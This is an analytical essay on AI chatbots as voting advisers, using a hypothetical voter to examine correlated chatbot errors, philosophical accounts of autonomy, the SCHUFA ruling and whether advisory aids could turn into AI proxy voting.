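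An adviser that improves every voter's judgment can still make a large group less reliable. Suppose everyone copies an adviser that is right 90 percent of the time. Each of Estlund's voters improves from 51 to 90 percent, and the majority in the group of 250 improves from 62 to 90. But the majority in the group of 10,000 falls from 98 to 90, because every vote now repeats the adviser's opinion. Each voter in the larger group has a good reason to follow the adviser, even though the majority would be more reliable if they didn't. *Are good leaders truly good?*, a 2023 philosophy paper, similarly argues that the jury theorem can fail if a leader's opinions are reliable.

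I would not put much weight on the fall from 98 percent, since real voters are never independent. They already read the same news and hear the same campaigns, so a large electorate can be wrong whenever the shared evidence is misleading. A sound adviser that brought in better evidence could easily make the majority more reliable.

Estlund also shows that voters can follow a leader and still be independent of each other. In his example, the leader is right 80 percent of the time, and following him raises each of two voters' chances of being right from 55 to 60 percent. Knowing whether one voter is right still doesn't help predict whether the other is. They stay independent because, when the leader is right, they disagree with each other more often than chance would predict. People who get the same recommendation from the same chatbot have no obvious reason to disagree in this way.

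### How much confirmation reduces a shared tilt

An adviser's effect on an election depends on how many people use it, how many recommendations its tilt changes, and how far users follow them:

party's gain = share of voters using the adviser × share of users whose top recommendation changes × share of those votes that move

Suppose 30 percent of voters use one adviser, and its tilt changes the top recommendation for 10 percent of them, about the size of Gemini's tilt towards the AfD in the German study. Suppose also that being ranked first moves 4 percent of votes, the middle of the 2-to-6-point range that Frese and colleagues found for a voting advice application. The party gains 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points. If a proxy cast the same recommendations automatically, the last factor would be 1 and the party would gain 3 percentage points.

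The calculation assumes that every changed recommendation favours the same party, that users vote as often as everyone else, and that they don't pass the advice on to friends. The 3-point figure also assumes that an untilted proxy would have cast all those votes for other parties. If all the votes come from the party's main rival, its lead over that rival changes by twice as much, 0.24 or 6 points.

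The 4 percent figure matters most for the comparison with proxies. The table varies only this figure, for an election with 5 million votes.

| Share of votes that move | Where the figure comes from | Party's gain | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | Middle of the range for a party ranking | 0.12 points | 6,000 |
| 6.7 percent | Undecided voters in the British experiment | 0.20 points | about 10,000 |
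| 25 percent | Invented | 0.75 points | 37,500 |
| 50 percent | Invented | 1.5 points | 75,000 |
| 73 percent | Wrong chatbot answers accepted in Shaw and Nave's puzzles | 2.2 points | about 110,000 |
| 100 percent | A proxy | 3 points | 150,000 |

Leaving the choice to voters removes 96 percent of the tilt's effect at 4 percent, but only about a quarter of it at 73 percent. The 73 percent figure from the puzzles is probably too high here, because some participants would have given the same wrong answer without a chatbot. But 4 percent may be too low for a chatbot that recommends a vote on an obscure measure, and nobody seems to have measured the figure for a pre-filled ballot.

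The 30 percent figure is a guess about the future. Before the UK's local elections in May 2026, nearly 5 percent of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, according to Erikson, and one in ten Dutch citizens planned to use chatbot advice in the October 2025 election. If 5 percent of voters used the same biased chatbot and 4 percent of their votes moved, the party it favored would gain only 0.2 percentage points.

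### Do the leading models make the same mistakes?

Competition between chatbots would limit the damage if they were biased in different directions, because their users' mistakes would partly cancel out, but the most direct evidence about voting advice is discouraging. Before the Dutch election in October 2025, the national data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established voting advice applications. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 percent (*AP warns*, 2025).

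The two parties were the far-right PVV, with 30 percent of recommendations, and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, with 25 percent (DutchNews.nl, *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns*, 2025). The chatbots seem to have sent most right-leaning voters to the first and most left-leaning voters to the second. These errors might cancel out between left and right, but the parties in between would lose votes to both sides. The University of Amsterdam (2025) notes that the chatbots almost never recommended some parties, including the Christian Democrats, even to voters who perfectly matched those parties' positions.

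Researchers have more often asked models for their own positions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* gave a Swiss voting questionnaire to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models were left of the parliament's centre. Leading models from 19 families had an average agreement score of 92.3 percent with each other, compared with 88.6 percent for politicians in the same party. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, 2026) tested models on thousands of Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions and found a similar left-leaning or centrist tendency, with a negative bias towards right-wing conservative parties.

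But a model's own political leaning poorly predicts its voting advice. The Dutch chatbots recommended the PVV most often, and Gemini recommended the AfD too often in Germany, though a leftward lean would suggest the opposite. The leaning also depends on the questions asked. In the Swiss study, most models agreed most with centre and centre-right parties when tested on 48 real referendums instead of the questionnaire.

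The models also differed widely on the referendums. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 and Mistral on 8, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative, while no other model leaned significantly towards yes or no. A citizen who asked Grok about Measure 12 might get a no for reasons that have nothing to do with rent. NPR reports that in the October 2026 audit of election answers, Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors among the seven systems tested, so many of their users would have done better with another chatbot.

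Outside politics, models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models, even those from different companies, made more similar errors. If that continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones will be harder to catch by consulting another company's model.

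Forecasts are closer to what Marta needs when she asks how many flats her city would lose. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Studies of human forecasters typically find 0.1 to 0.3. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once, so some correlation is unavoidable for people as well as models.

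Spiro also checked whether forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus had moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT's release, and found no detectable effect. This is only slightly reassuring. The test could easily have missed a small effect. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, whereas Marta has more reason to follow a chatbot's advice about the water board.

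### Asking more than one model

Checking a second or third chatbot is common advice, but it helps less when the chatbots make the same errors. Suppose three models are each right 80 percent of the time on questions that have a correct answer. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2 percent of the time and all three are wrong 0.8 percent of the time, so a voter can be 98.5 percent confident in an answer they agree on. If the three always give the same answer, that answer is right only 80 percent of the time. If they always give the same answer on half of the questions and err independently on the rest, an answer they agree on is right about 86 percent of the time.

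Marta can't tell which of these situations she is in. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same to its user whether every adviser is right or every adviser is wrong. They also show that some disagreement is common even when the majority is right. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61 percent of cases.

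So if chatbots disagree, Marta has a good reason to read the official guide, but their agreement is only a weak reason to skip it. She would learn more from a source that doesn't share the chatbots' tendencies, such as her neighbour or the two campaigns' printed arguments.

### Measures written for AI readers

The calculation so far assumes that an adviser's tilt is accidental. But if many voters ask the same few models about a measure, its sponsors have a reason to create a tilt by wording the measure so that those models describe it favourably. They would not have to persuade each voter separately, because wording that worked on one popular model could affect the advice to all of its users.

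In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes a shareholder-voting agent that he taught his views on how companies should be run. Rewording a proposal could still reverse the agent's advice. His trial was small and informal, so it doesn't show how often this would happen or how well newer models would resist. Hall concluded that people should treat AI as one adviser among many and not let it vote alone.

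He also imagines a California election in 2028 in which 40 percent of voters get some help from AI. In his scenario, the sponsors of a housing measure test their draft on the major models instead of focus groups, and the measure passes. For company votes, he worries that three AI systems could control 80 percent of the votes, replacing the two big proxy advisers with a group hardly larger.

Nobody seems to have shown that a real ballot measure was worded for its effect on AI models, though campaigns already write web pages for chatbots to pick up. Sponsors have always tested wording on people, but voters, journalists and judges can read a slogan and object to it. They may not notice wording chosen for its effect on a model, because it may look ordinary to them.

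Reading the ballot herself protects Marta least when the measure is technical, which is also when a sponsor would have the most to gain. Hall suggests that tools should warn users when small changes in a proposal's wording would reverse the advice. The text of a measure is public, so opponents could also help by testing it on the same models before the election.

### Newspapers, parties and official guides

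Voters have long taken advice from sources that reach many people at once. Before each federal vote, Swiss citizens receive an official booklet with arguments on both sides and the government's recommendation. Political parties also issue recommendations. In 1994, Estlund discussed parties and the national press as opinion leaders.

In one respect, these sources correlate votes more than a chatbot does, because they give every reader the same recommendation. A newspaper that endorses Measure 12 pushes all its readers towards yes, and a party slate does the same in thirty contests. A chatbot that works from each user's values can recommend yes to Marta and no to her landlord. Only its errors have to be common to many users, and in the calculation those errors affected one user in ten.

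However, a newspaper's readers know what it recommended and usually know its politics, so they can discount the advice or buy a rival paper. Parties that disagree also push their followers in opposite directions, which keeps any one party from deciding the result alone. Chatbots don't offer the same variety if their errors are as similar as the Dutch test suggests. Chatbot companies don't disclose how they train the models or how the chatbots choose sources, as the researcher Rafael Batista told NPR, so users can't easily allow for a slant.

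A chatbot's political bias is also spread across private conversations. A reader can find a newspaper's endorsement on one page, but the Dutch authority had to compare chatbots' recommendations across many cases to discover which parties they favoured. It published its warning about a week before the election, early enough for voters to use another source. A company can replace its model at any time, and earlier test results may not apply to the new one.

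## Is a ratified recommendation the voter's own vote?

A vote is legally the voter's own even if she confirmed an AI's recommendation without reading it. Whether she governed herself depends on how she came to confirm it. A voter who reads fairly chosen reasons and accepts them passes all the tests philosophers have proposed for this. The tests give different results for a voter who trusts a tool without looking, and for one who would have confirmed the opposite advice just as readily. Many people who follow a party or a union would do no better on these tests, so AI advice is not uniquely bad, though its influence can be hidden in ways that a party leaflet's can't.

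### Four ways to confirm

Suppose an aid recommends a yes on Measure 12 and Marta confirms it. She might have done so in any of these ways:

- Persuaded: she reads the aid's reasons, thinks about her neighbour's point about builders, and decides that the aid is right.
- Trusting: she doesn't read the reasons. At the last election she checked the aid's recommendations carefully and agreed with nearly all of them, so now she relies on it.
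- Tired: Measure 12 is the twenty-eighth contest on her ballot, it is almost midnight, and she presses "confirm" to be done with it.
- Suggestible: she skims the reasons and they sound sensible. If the aid had recommended a no on the same measure in the same tone, that would have sounded sensible too, and she would have confirmed it. She doesn't realize this about herself.

These four can overlap, since a tired voter is often suggestible as well. Experiments on automation bias suggest that confirmations by tired or suggestible voters would be common. Nobody could tell the four apart by looking at the ballot.

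### Would she stand by what moved her?

The best-known test comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to resist the craving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Frankfurt thinks a person acts freely if she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire that does move her. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain that he was writing about free will, but others adopted his idea as an account of autonomy.

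Persuaded Marta passes, because she is glad that concern for long-time tenants moved her. Trusting Marta also passes if she is content to vote by a tool she has checked. When Marta is tired, the wish to go to bed moves her. She fails if she would be embarrassed to learn that this decided her vote, but passes if she doesn't mind. On strict versions of the view, an addict who has no objection to being addicted also passes. Suggestible Marta passes easily, since she sincerely approves of the concern for tenants that the aid appealed to.

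That seems too generous, because her approval may itself come from the aid. If a chatbot has spent months encouraging her to think about housing in terms of tenants' rights, it has also shaped her view that this is a good way to decide. Critics of Frankfurt argue more generally that manipulation can taint a person's judgement of her desires as easily as the desires themselves, and that checking that judgement against a higher one leads to an infinite regress.

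Gerald Dworkin, who defended a similar view, later dropped the requirement that a person identify with her desire, and required only that she be able to ask whether she does. This avoids a different problem, since people often act on traits they don't fully approve of and still act as themselves. But even Marta, tired at midnight, was able to ask that question, so nearly every voter passes Dworkin's later test, and we can't learn much about confirmation from it.

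Some accounts of autonomy, including Michael Bratman's, are more useful for long ballots. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes them, a person governs herself only if her action also fits her longer-term plans. Suppose that on Sunday Marta decides to study Measure 12 and follow the aid on minor offices. On Tuesday night she confirms its choice for the water board without reading about it. Even if she is exhausted, she is carrying out a decision she made when she was alert. But if she also confirms its choice on Measure 12 without having studied the measure, she is abandoning that decision.

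### How did she come to want a yes?

John Christman and others think a person's autonomy depends on her history as well as her present attitudes, so whether Marta is autonomous depends partly on the process that gave her the preference. One way to apply this is to imagine showing her the whole process, including the parts the company does not disclose, and ask whether she would object.

Suppose the aid gave the persuaded Marta three true reasons to vote yes because they were the most relevant to what she had told it. She would have no complaint. Now suppose it gave her the same three reasons because a campaign had paid the company to leave out the exception for new tenants. Marta reads the same words, thinks just as hard and presses the same button. On the historical view, her vote is autonomous in the first case but probably not in the second. She can't tell which vote she has cast, and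 nothing she does when she confirms it can settle whether it is autonomous.

Trusting Marta has an acceptable history if the aid earned her trust honestly. She would have reason to object if the company had tuned the aid to do well on the contests that voters usually check. Tired Marta has almost no history to examine, because she wanted to finish and never came to want a yes. A suggestible voter would probably be unhappy to learn how easily she would have gone the other way, even if nobody had tried to exploit her suggestibility.

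### Would different reasons have changed her vote?

John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza and Susan Wolf are among the philosophers who tie self-government to reasons. On this kind of account, a person governs herself only if her motives, or the mental processes behind them, respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against what she does. To test Marta's vote, suppose the final text of Measure 12 had exempted small buildings, including hers. If she had read the aid's reasons carefully, she would have noticed the exemption and reconsidered. At midnight she would have noticed only something glaring, such as a measure to abolish tenants' rights.

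Suggestible Marta clearly fails. She is rubber-stamping, so a different recommendation would change her vote even if the measure stayed the same.

Trusting Marta is harder to judge. She too would have confirmed a no, but whether that counts against the vote being her own depends on why the aid would have recommended it. Someone who trusts a thermometer will believe whatever temperature it shows, which is reasonable if the thermometer is accurate. Similarly, if the aid would have recommended a no only because the measure was worse for tenants, her vote still depends, through the aid, on the reasons for and against the measure, but if it would have done so because the company had adjusted the model, her vote depends on the company.

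Her trust is reasonable because she would withdraw it and start checking if she read that the aid favoured one side. Even so, she responds to reasons for trusting the aid, not to reasons for capping rents. Whether that is enough to make the vote her own depends on whether software outside her head can count as part of her thinking, and accounts based on "mental processes" don't obviously allow this.

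A milder view, which Christman and Alfred Mele defend, requires only that she can evaluate her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, even if some of those beliefs are false. The two views differ when an aid gets a fact wrong. Suppose it told Marta that the cap covers new tenants, and she voted yes for that reason. On the milder view, she governed herself but was mistaken. On the stricter view, she arguably didn't govern herself, because she authorized a vote to protect new tenants and a yes vote does not do that. The milder view seems better suited to elections, because on the stricter view anyone who believed a false campaign leaflet would have failed to govern herself, however carefully she thought about it.

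### Did someone manipulate her?

Philosophers agree that manipulation undermines autonomy, but they disagree about what separates it from ordinary influence. Everyone makes choices in response to circumstances they didn't choose. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) accepts that many outside influences can change a person's view while leaving it her own, but argues that what it calls digital rhetoric tends to undermine that ownership.

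On one view, an influence is manipulative if it makes someone's reasoning less sensitive to the reasons for and against a choice. Hiding the exception for new tenants would be manipulative by this test, but making a strong and accurate case for the cap would not. Another view focuses on self-trust, because people need some confidence in their own judgement to form a view. An aid that warned Marta about half of her votes could weaken that confidence even if it made no false statements, until she felt that the software was a better judge of her values than she was.

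A careful voter can still fail this test. The reasons that persuaded Marta may have been a slanted selection. When she is tired and accepts recommendations without checking them, it may be that nobody has manipulated her. But the company would be exploiting her tiredness if it knew that people stop checking after twenty contests and put the recommendations it cared about at the end.

Other philosophers hold that nobody governs herself if causes outside her control fully explain her motives. This view would count neither votes cast with AI nor votes cast without it as the voter's own, so it doesn't help compare them.

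| How she confirms | She endorses what moved her | Acceptable history | Responsive to reasons | Free from manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | Yes | Yes, if the aid chose its reasons fairly | Yes | Depends on the company |
| Trusting | Yes | Yes, if the aid earned her trust honestly | Only through the aid | Depends on the company |
| Tired | Only if she doesn't mind | Doubtful | Barely | Yes, unless the design exploits tiredness |
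| Suggestible | Yes | Doubtful | No | Depends on the company |

The tests' results differ most for the suggestible voter, who passes the endorsement test but fails the test of responsiveness to reasons. Responsiveness to reasons is probably the better test, because a vote on Measure 12 should express the voter's judgement about Measure 12. If the voter would have confirmed whatever the aid recommended, the vote expresses the judgement of whoever built the aid. Responsiveness to reasons is also the easiest of these tests to run as an experiment, by comparing how often people confirm right and wrong recommendations.

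The trusting voter is a problem for anyone who prefers advisory aids to AI proxies. If her vote is her own because she chose the aid on good grounds and would drop it if it went wrong, then the votes of a proxy she chose in the same way should be equally her own. In neither case has she judged Measure 12. Defenders of advisory aids must therefore accept either that a trusting voter's vote is less her own than it looks, or that a proxy's vote is more her own than they had thought. Confirmation does give her a chance to stop at Measure 12, but that chance matters little if she never considers using it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that keeping the final choice over whether to use what an AI agent has made does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out.

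### The argument from parties and unions

Voters have long relied on other people's recommendations. They vote for a party's whole slate, do as their union suggests, or ask a friend who follows politics. In Australia, party volunteers hand out how-to-vote cards that show supporters how to number every candidate. People generally regard a vote copied from such a card as the voter's own. So if Marta's vote is her own when she copies the tenants' union's leaflet, it should also be her own when she copies a chatbot's answer.

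The philosophy of action offers some support for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who follows another person's advice still has to judge that she should follow it, and nobody else can make that judgement for her. David Archard concludes in *Ethical expertise* that political deference is not in itself morally troubling. A democracy would also be hard to run without such deference, since no citizen can work out the effects of every tax, bond and zoning rule on her ballot.

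But the same encyclopedia entry compares a person who has lost control of her motives to a political leader who has the title but no real power. A president who signs whatever laws the army puts in front of him doesn't govern. Similarly, Marta could judge that she should follow the aid and still have no real control over her vote.

Critics of the comparison with parties and unions usually reply that human advisers differ from an AI in some important way. This reply has four versions, some much stronger than others.

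The first concerns interests. Marta knows what the tenants' union wants, so she can discount its advice, but she doesn't know what a chatbot company wants. This is a fair point about general chatbots, but the problem isn't really specific to AI. The tenants' union could release an aid under its own name, and the union's interests would be as plain as they are in its leaflet. Human advisers can also hide their interests. The friend who warns Marta against Measure 12 may own a flat he hasn't mentioned.

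Another reply is that human advisers can be held to account. Lazar and Manuali make this argument about summaries of public consultations. A civil servant can be held to account for a misleading summary, but a model cannot. Each civil servant can also read only so much, so their individual biases are likely to cancel out over many summaries, while a model's biases affect far more cases. The argument applies fairly well to voting advice. Marta can confront her neighbour, union members can replace their leaders, and a party that misleads its supporters may lose them. The company behind a model can also lose customers or face a regulator, but only if someone notices the problem.

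However, accountability matters more to whether Marta should trust the advice than to whether the vote is hers. If she weighs the reasons and agrees with them, it doesn't matter much who is accountable for them. A voter who blindly follows a party doesn't become autonomous just because the party faces re-election. Accountability matters most when a voter takes the advice on trust, because it helps make that trust reasonable.

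Some people also object that a machine has no stake in the result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human moral decisions affect the lives of the people who make them, which would not be true even of a hypothetical "moral" language model. The neighbour may pay more rent if Measure 12 fails, but the chatbot will not. But having a stake doesn't make someone a good adviser. Marta's landlord has a larger stake in Measure 12 than almost anyone, and she would be unwise to let him fill in her ballot. A stake helps only if it gives the adviser the same interests as Marta. For some questions people look for advisers without a stake, which is why California prints a nonpartisan analyst's estimates in its voter guide.

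The best reply is that a tailored adviser can hide its influence. The landlords' association can rebut a union's leaflet, but not an answer that only Marta sees. *When History Overrides Intent* cites research on how digital manipulation can exploit vulnerabilities a system has learned about a person. If a chatbot had learned that Marta was afraid of losing her flat, it could mention eviction whenever it was trying to steer her towards a yes, and she might take this for an ordinary part of the explanation.

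Friends and canvassers also tailor what they say, and the persuasion experiments found that personalizing an argument added little to its effect. But hidden influence can be objectionable even when it is weak. On the historical view, the test is whether Marta would object to the influence if she could see it, and when an aid gives her a private, tailored answer, neither she nor anyone else is likely to see the influence. This objection applies to aids that tailor their advice in secret, and is much weaker against an aid that publishes its instructions and gives everyone the same reasons.

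When Marta follows the tenants' union, she also expresses solidarity with other tenants, and she can go to its meetings and argue that it should oppose the measure. She can do neither by following a chatbot. But the union's leaflet is about tenants in general, while an aid that works from Marta's own answers could take account of her wish for more housing, which the union may not share. A voter who values political membership will prefer the leaflet, while one who cares mainly about how well a vote fits her own goals may prefer the aid.

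The comparison with loyal party voters therefore refutes the claim that no vote cast on an AI's recommendation can be the voter's own. It doesn't show that every such vote is autonomous, because it could equally mean that some loyal party voters aren't autonomous either. Some philosophers accept that result because they think a person who lets someone else direct her choices lacks autonomy, even if she freely chose the arrangement. The usual objection is that this view would deny autonomy to people whose way of life involves obedience, such as a nun who votes as her order advises, just because others disapprove of how they live.

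### Accepting a value on someone's word

Relying on someone else for moral judgements can seem odd in a way that relying on them for facts does not. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) gives the example of a person who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. She can ask a friend whether animals suffer and believe the answer. But many philosophers see a problem if she asks whether eating meat is wrong, believes the friend's bare "yes" and gives up meat. Hills is concerned only with advice that someone accepts without reasons. Taking moral advice and thinking critically about it is fine.

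Hills's own explanation is that we should aim for moral understanding as well as true moral beliefs. A person with moral understanding can explain in her own words why something is right and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. Persuaded Marta could tell her neighbour why she is voting yes, and could probably work out what to think of a measure that capped rents in newer buildings, but Trusting Marta could do neither. She may do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, like a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right.

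Robert Howell worries more about character. A moral belief that someone accepts on trust may be unconnected to her feelings or her other beliefs. Marta might vote for a rent cap this year and against a nearly identical one next year without sensing any conflict. Hills replies that moral beliefs based on intuition can be just as isolated, and that trusting a reliable adviser may be a first step towards a more coherent view.

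Other philosophers see little or nothing wrong with moral deference. Karen Jones describes Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing it unless it is blatant. Jones thinks he should believe women he knows when they tell him that certain men are sexist, even though he can't see why. Julia Markovits compares someone who follows moral advice to a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommended it, and says the patient has acted for a good reason. Paulina Sliwa argues that many of the standard examples seem odd only because the people in them are ignorant of basic moral truths, which would be worrying no matter whom they asked. Hills herself thinks that relying on moral testimony is usually less than ideal but sometimes the best a person can do.

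A vote affects other people, which complicates this debate further. If thousands of households will live with the result of Measure 12, Marta has a reason to prefer the judgement most likely to be right over the one most her own. She can also vote as the aid recommends without adopting its moral view, as people often do with advice they remain unsure about. That would limit the damage to her character, but it wouldn't help her understand the measure any better.

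*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a simpler explanation of the oddity. If Luc asks a geography expert where Tartu is and she says Estonia, he can believe her. Moral deference looks suspicious because the adviser is usually no better placed to judge than the person asking. This fits voting aids well. A chatbot may know far more than Marta about the legal text of Measure 12, but she has little reason to think it is a better judge of how much a secure home matters. If the explanation is correct, deferring to a model would look less suspicious if the model were shown to be a better moral judge than its users, but there is no agreed way to show that.

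It would help if an aid could supply the facts on a ballot measure and leave the values to the voter. Sometimes it nearly can. Suppose Measure 12 would protect 5,000 households and cost the city 2,000 rental flats, and let *k* be how many times worse Marta considers the loss of one flat than one household going without protection. She should vote yes if

5,000 > 2,000 × *k*, which means *k* < 2.5

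The aid could show her this break-even point instead of a recommendation. If she thinks losing a flat is twice as bad, she should vote yes, and if she thinks it is three times as bad, she should vote no. She then relies on the aid for the forecast but makes the value judgement herself.

But the separation is only partial. If the city would lose 1,000 flats instead of 2,000, the break-even point rises from 2.5 to 5, and a voter with a *k* of 3 should switch from no to yes. An aid could therefore change her vote without changing her values, by choosing one campaign's estimate over the other's. Someone also has to decide what to count. The formula leaves out people who have yet to move to the city, and it counts a family of six the same as a person living alone. Terms such as "fair rent" or "affordable" combine description with value judgment. Most ballot measures don't come with two numbers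 to compare, and a choice between candidates hardly ever does.

### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law has faced a similar question. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether a company makes a decision if it only supplies a score and someone else acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that uses statistics to estimate how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

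The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in effect argued that its automated score was not a decision and that banks made the lending decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score that plays such a determining role is itself an automated decision.

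The court worried that if the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would escape the rules because it didn't make the decision. The bank would have to explain its refusal but usually couldn't, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. A voter who confirms a recommendation is in much the same position as the bank. Marta makes the formal decision, but the company has the information that explains it and can truthfully say that it only gave advice.

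The ruling almost certainly doesn't make a voting aid's recommendation an automated decision in law. It protects people from decisions that others make about them, such as the bank's refusal to give the woman a loan, whereas Marta is deciding for herself. The regulation also allows automated decisions if the person explicitly consents and there are safeguards such as a right to human intervention. It sets stricter conditions for some kinds of data, including political opinions.

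The court's way of thinking carries over to voting. It looked at what normally happened after a low score, not only at who had the last word. For voters, the equivalent would be evidence that they confirm the aid's recommendations even when those recommendations are wrong, since a high rate of agreement alone proves little. The ruling also suggests that more than one party can be responsible, because treating the score as a decision didn't mean that the bank had decided nothing. Similarly, a law could require a company to explain its recommendations and answer for their slant while still counting the vote as Marta's.

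### A valid vote need not be an autonomous one

Marta's vote counts if she is eligible and fills in her ballot according to the rules, whether she studied Measure 12 for a week or pressed "confirm" half asleep. Election officials don't ask voters for their reasons, so all four ways of confirming produce valid votes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic from ideal autonomy, which helps explain why this is right. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. Most adults must count as having it, because equal political standing depends on it. Ideal autonomy means being as authentic and as free from manipulation as possible, and perhaps nobody achieves it. The right to vote rests on basic autonomy, which Marta doesn't lose by being tired. The tests in this section are more demanding, and they are better suited to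 judging how well an aid serves its users than whether those users should have a vote.

Examining voters' reasons to decide which votes count would be dangerous as well as impractical. It would end the secret ballot, and the examiner could discard votes by finding fault with the reasons behind them. Officials in the American South once used literacy tests in a similar way to keep Black citizens from voting.

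Autonomy can also vary between contests on one ballot. Marta may be fully autonomous on Measure 12, partly so on the mayor's race and hardly at all on the water board. Designers could therefore improve an aid without requiring her to think equally hard about every contest. The aid could ask her at the start which contests she wants to decide for herself, then give her reasons but no recommendation on those. On the rest, she would at least have chosen to rely on it.

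Respect for autonomy is a reason not to force even that much on her. Stopping a competent adult from making her own mistakes, for her own good, shows her less respect than letting her make them. If Marta wants to confirm all thirty recommendations unread, she is entitled to. But her right to be free from interference doesn't excuse a company that designed its aid so that she would confirm them unread.

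## Will advisory aids stay advisory?

Advisory aids will probably stay advisory in public elections as long as officials keep software from marking and submitting ballots. The aids themselves offer less protection, because if voters confirm an aid's recommendations without reading them, a small change would make it a proxy. Australian voters accepted a partial form of proxy voting without AI. For three decades, nearly all of them let a party complete their Senate ballots, until parliament ended the practice in 2016.

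### How advice could become automated voting

Suppose Marta spends five minutes checking each of the thirty recommendations on her ballot, or two and a half hours in all. If the aid is wrong 10 percent of the time and she catches every error, she spends 50 minutes for each error she finds. With an aid that is wrong 1 percent of the time, she finds about one error every three elections and spends more than eight hours on each. As the aid improves, checking feels more wasteful, and at some point she will probably stop.

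The company notices that most users accept all its recommendations, so it offers them a pre-filled ballot. After a few years of pressing "submit", Marta starts to wonder why she has to. Several companies already sell AI agents that fill in web forms and press buttons, so an agent would need no new technology to vote for her on an ordinary website. Each change saves her a little effort and seems too small to object to.

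In their excerpt in AI Frontiers, Schneier and Sanders suggest that if AI made it easier to decide how to vote, ballots could also grow to hundreds of items and come more often. Marta can study a few of her thirty contests and confirm the rest. With three hundred items every month, she might need a proxy just to keep up.

### When the slippery-slope argument is sound

The worry that advisory aids will lead to software casting votes is a slippery-slope argument. It is sound if each step makes the next one more likely, the steps are hard to reverse, and the end is worse than the beginning. It is a fallacy if it rests only on the claim that confirming a vote is no different from letting software cast it, because a confirmed vote doesn't count until the voter acts.

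A long series of steps is also less likely to be completed than it seems. Suppose advisory aids lead to proxies only if voters stop checking, accept pre-filled ballots and then want full automation, and lawmakers allow it. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. If lawmakers have only a 10 percent chance of agreeing, it falls to about 5 percent. And if proxies had a 3 percent chance of being adopted even without advisory aids, the aids would add only about two percentage points to the risk.

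Those numbers are invented, and the evidence for the real links is uneven.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Voters stop checking advice that is usually right | Experiments on other tasks, but none on ballots |
| Voters accept a ballot that someone else has filled in | Real votes by investment funds and in Australia |
| Software can cast the vote | True on ordinary websites, but most public elections don't use them |
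| Voters who never check will want automation | Assumed, and survey answers point the other way |
| Lawmakers will allow it | Assumed |

The evidence better supports the reasons voters might stop thinking about their ballots than the steps that would turn an aid into a proxy, which are mostly assumptions.

### What stands in the way

Election law is the most obvious barrier to advisory aids becoming proxies. Most democracies require a secret ballot and, like Britain, let someone else vote for a citizen only in narrow circumstances. An AI proxy would be hard to reconcile with ballot secrecy. Lawmakers can change these rules, but they would have to do so openly, and a company can't change them by updating its software.

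Officials also control the ballot. They decide who gets one, what counts as a valid mark and how it is returned. When people vote on paper in a booth, no company can fill in their ballots beforehand. The barrier is lower in a country like Estonia, where citizens can vote online, because software on a voter's own computer could fill in the ballot for them. Company policies against voting advice are a much weaker barrier, since a company can drop them at any time.

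Public opinion is harder to judge. In a survey on AI and democracy, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community's decisions handled. Only 3.7 percent chose an AI deciding for them, but only 8.4 percent chose a human deciding for them, so many people may object to handing the decision to anyone. About half, 49.7 percent, wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided.

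More people were willing to hand over part of the work. In the same survey, 30.6 percent were comfortable with an AI generating their arguments, 26.6 percent with it representing those arguments, and 9.5 percent with it attending a meeting in their place. Part of the gap between 30.6 and 3.7 percent comes from a difference in the questions, so it may overstate how firmly people separate help from delegation. One question asked what people would accept and the other what they would like most, and someone could accept an AI's decision while preferring to make her own.

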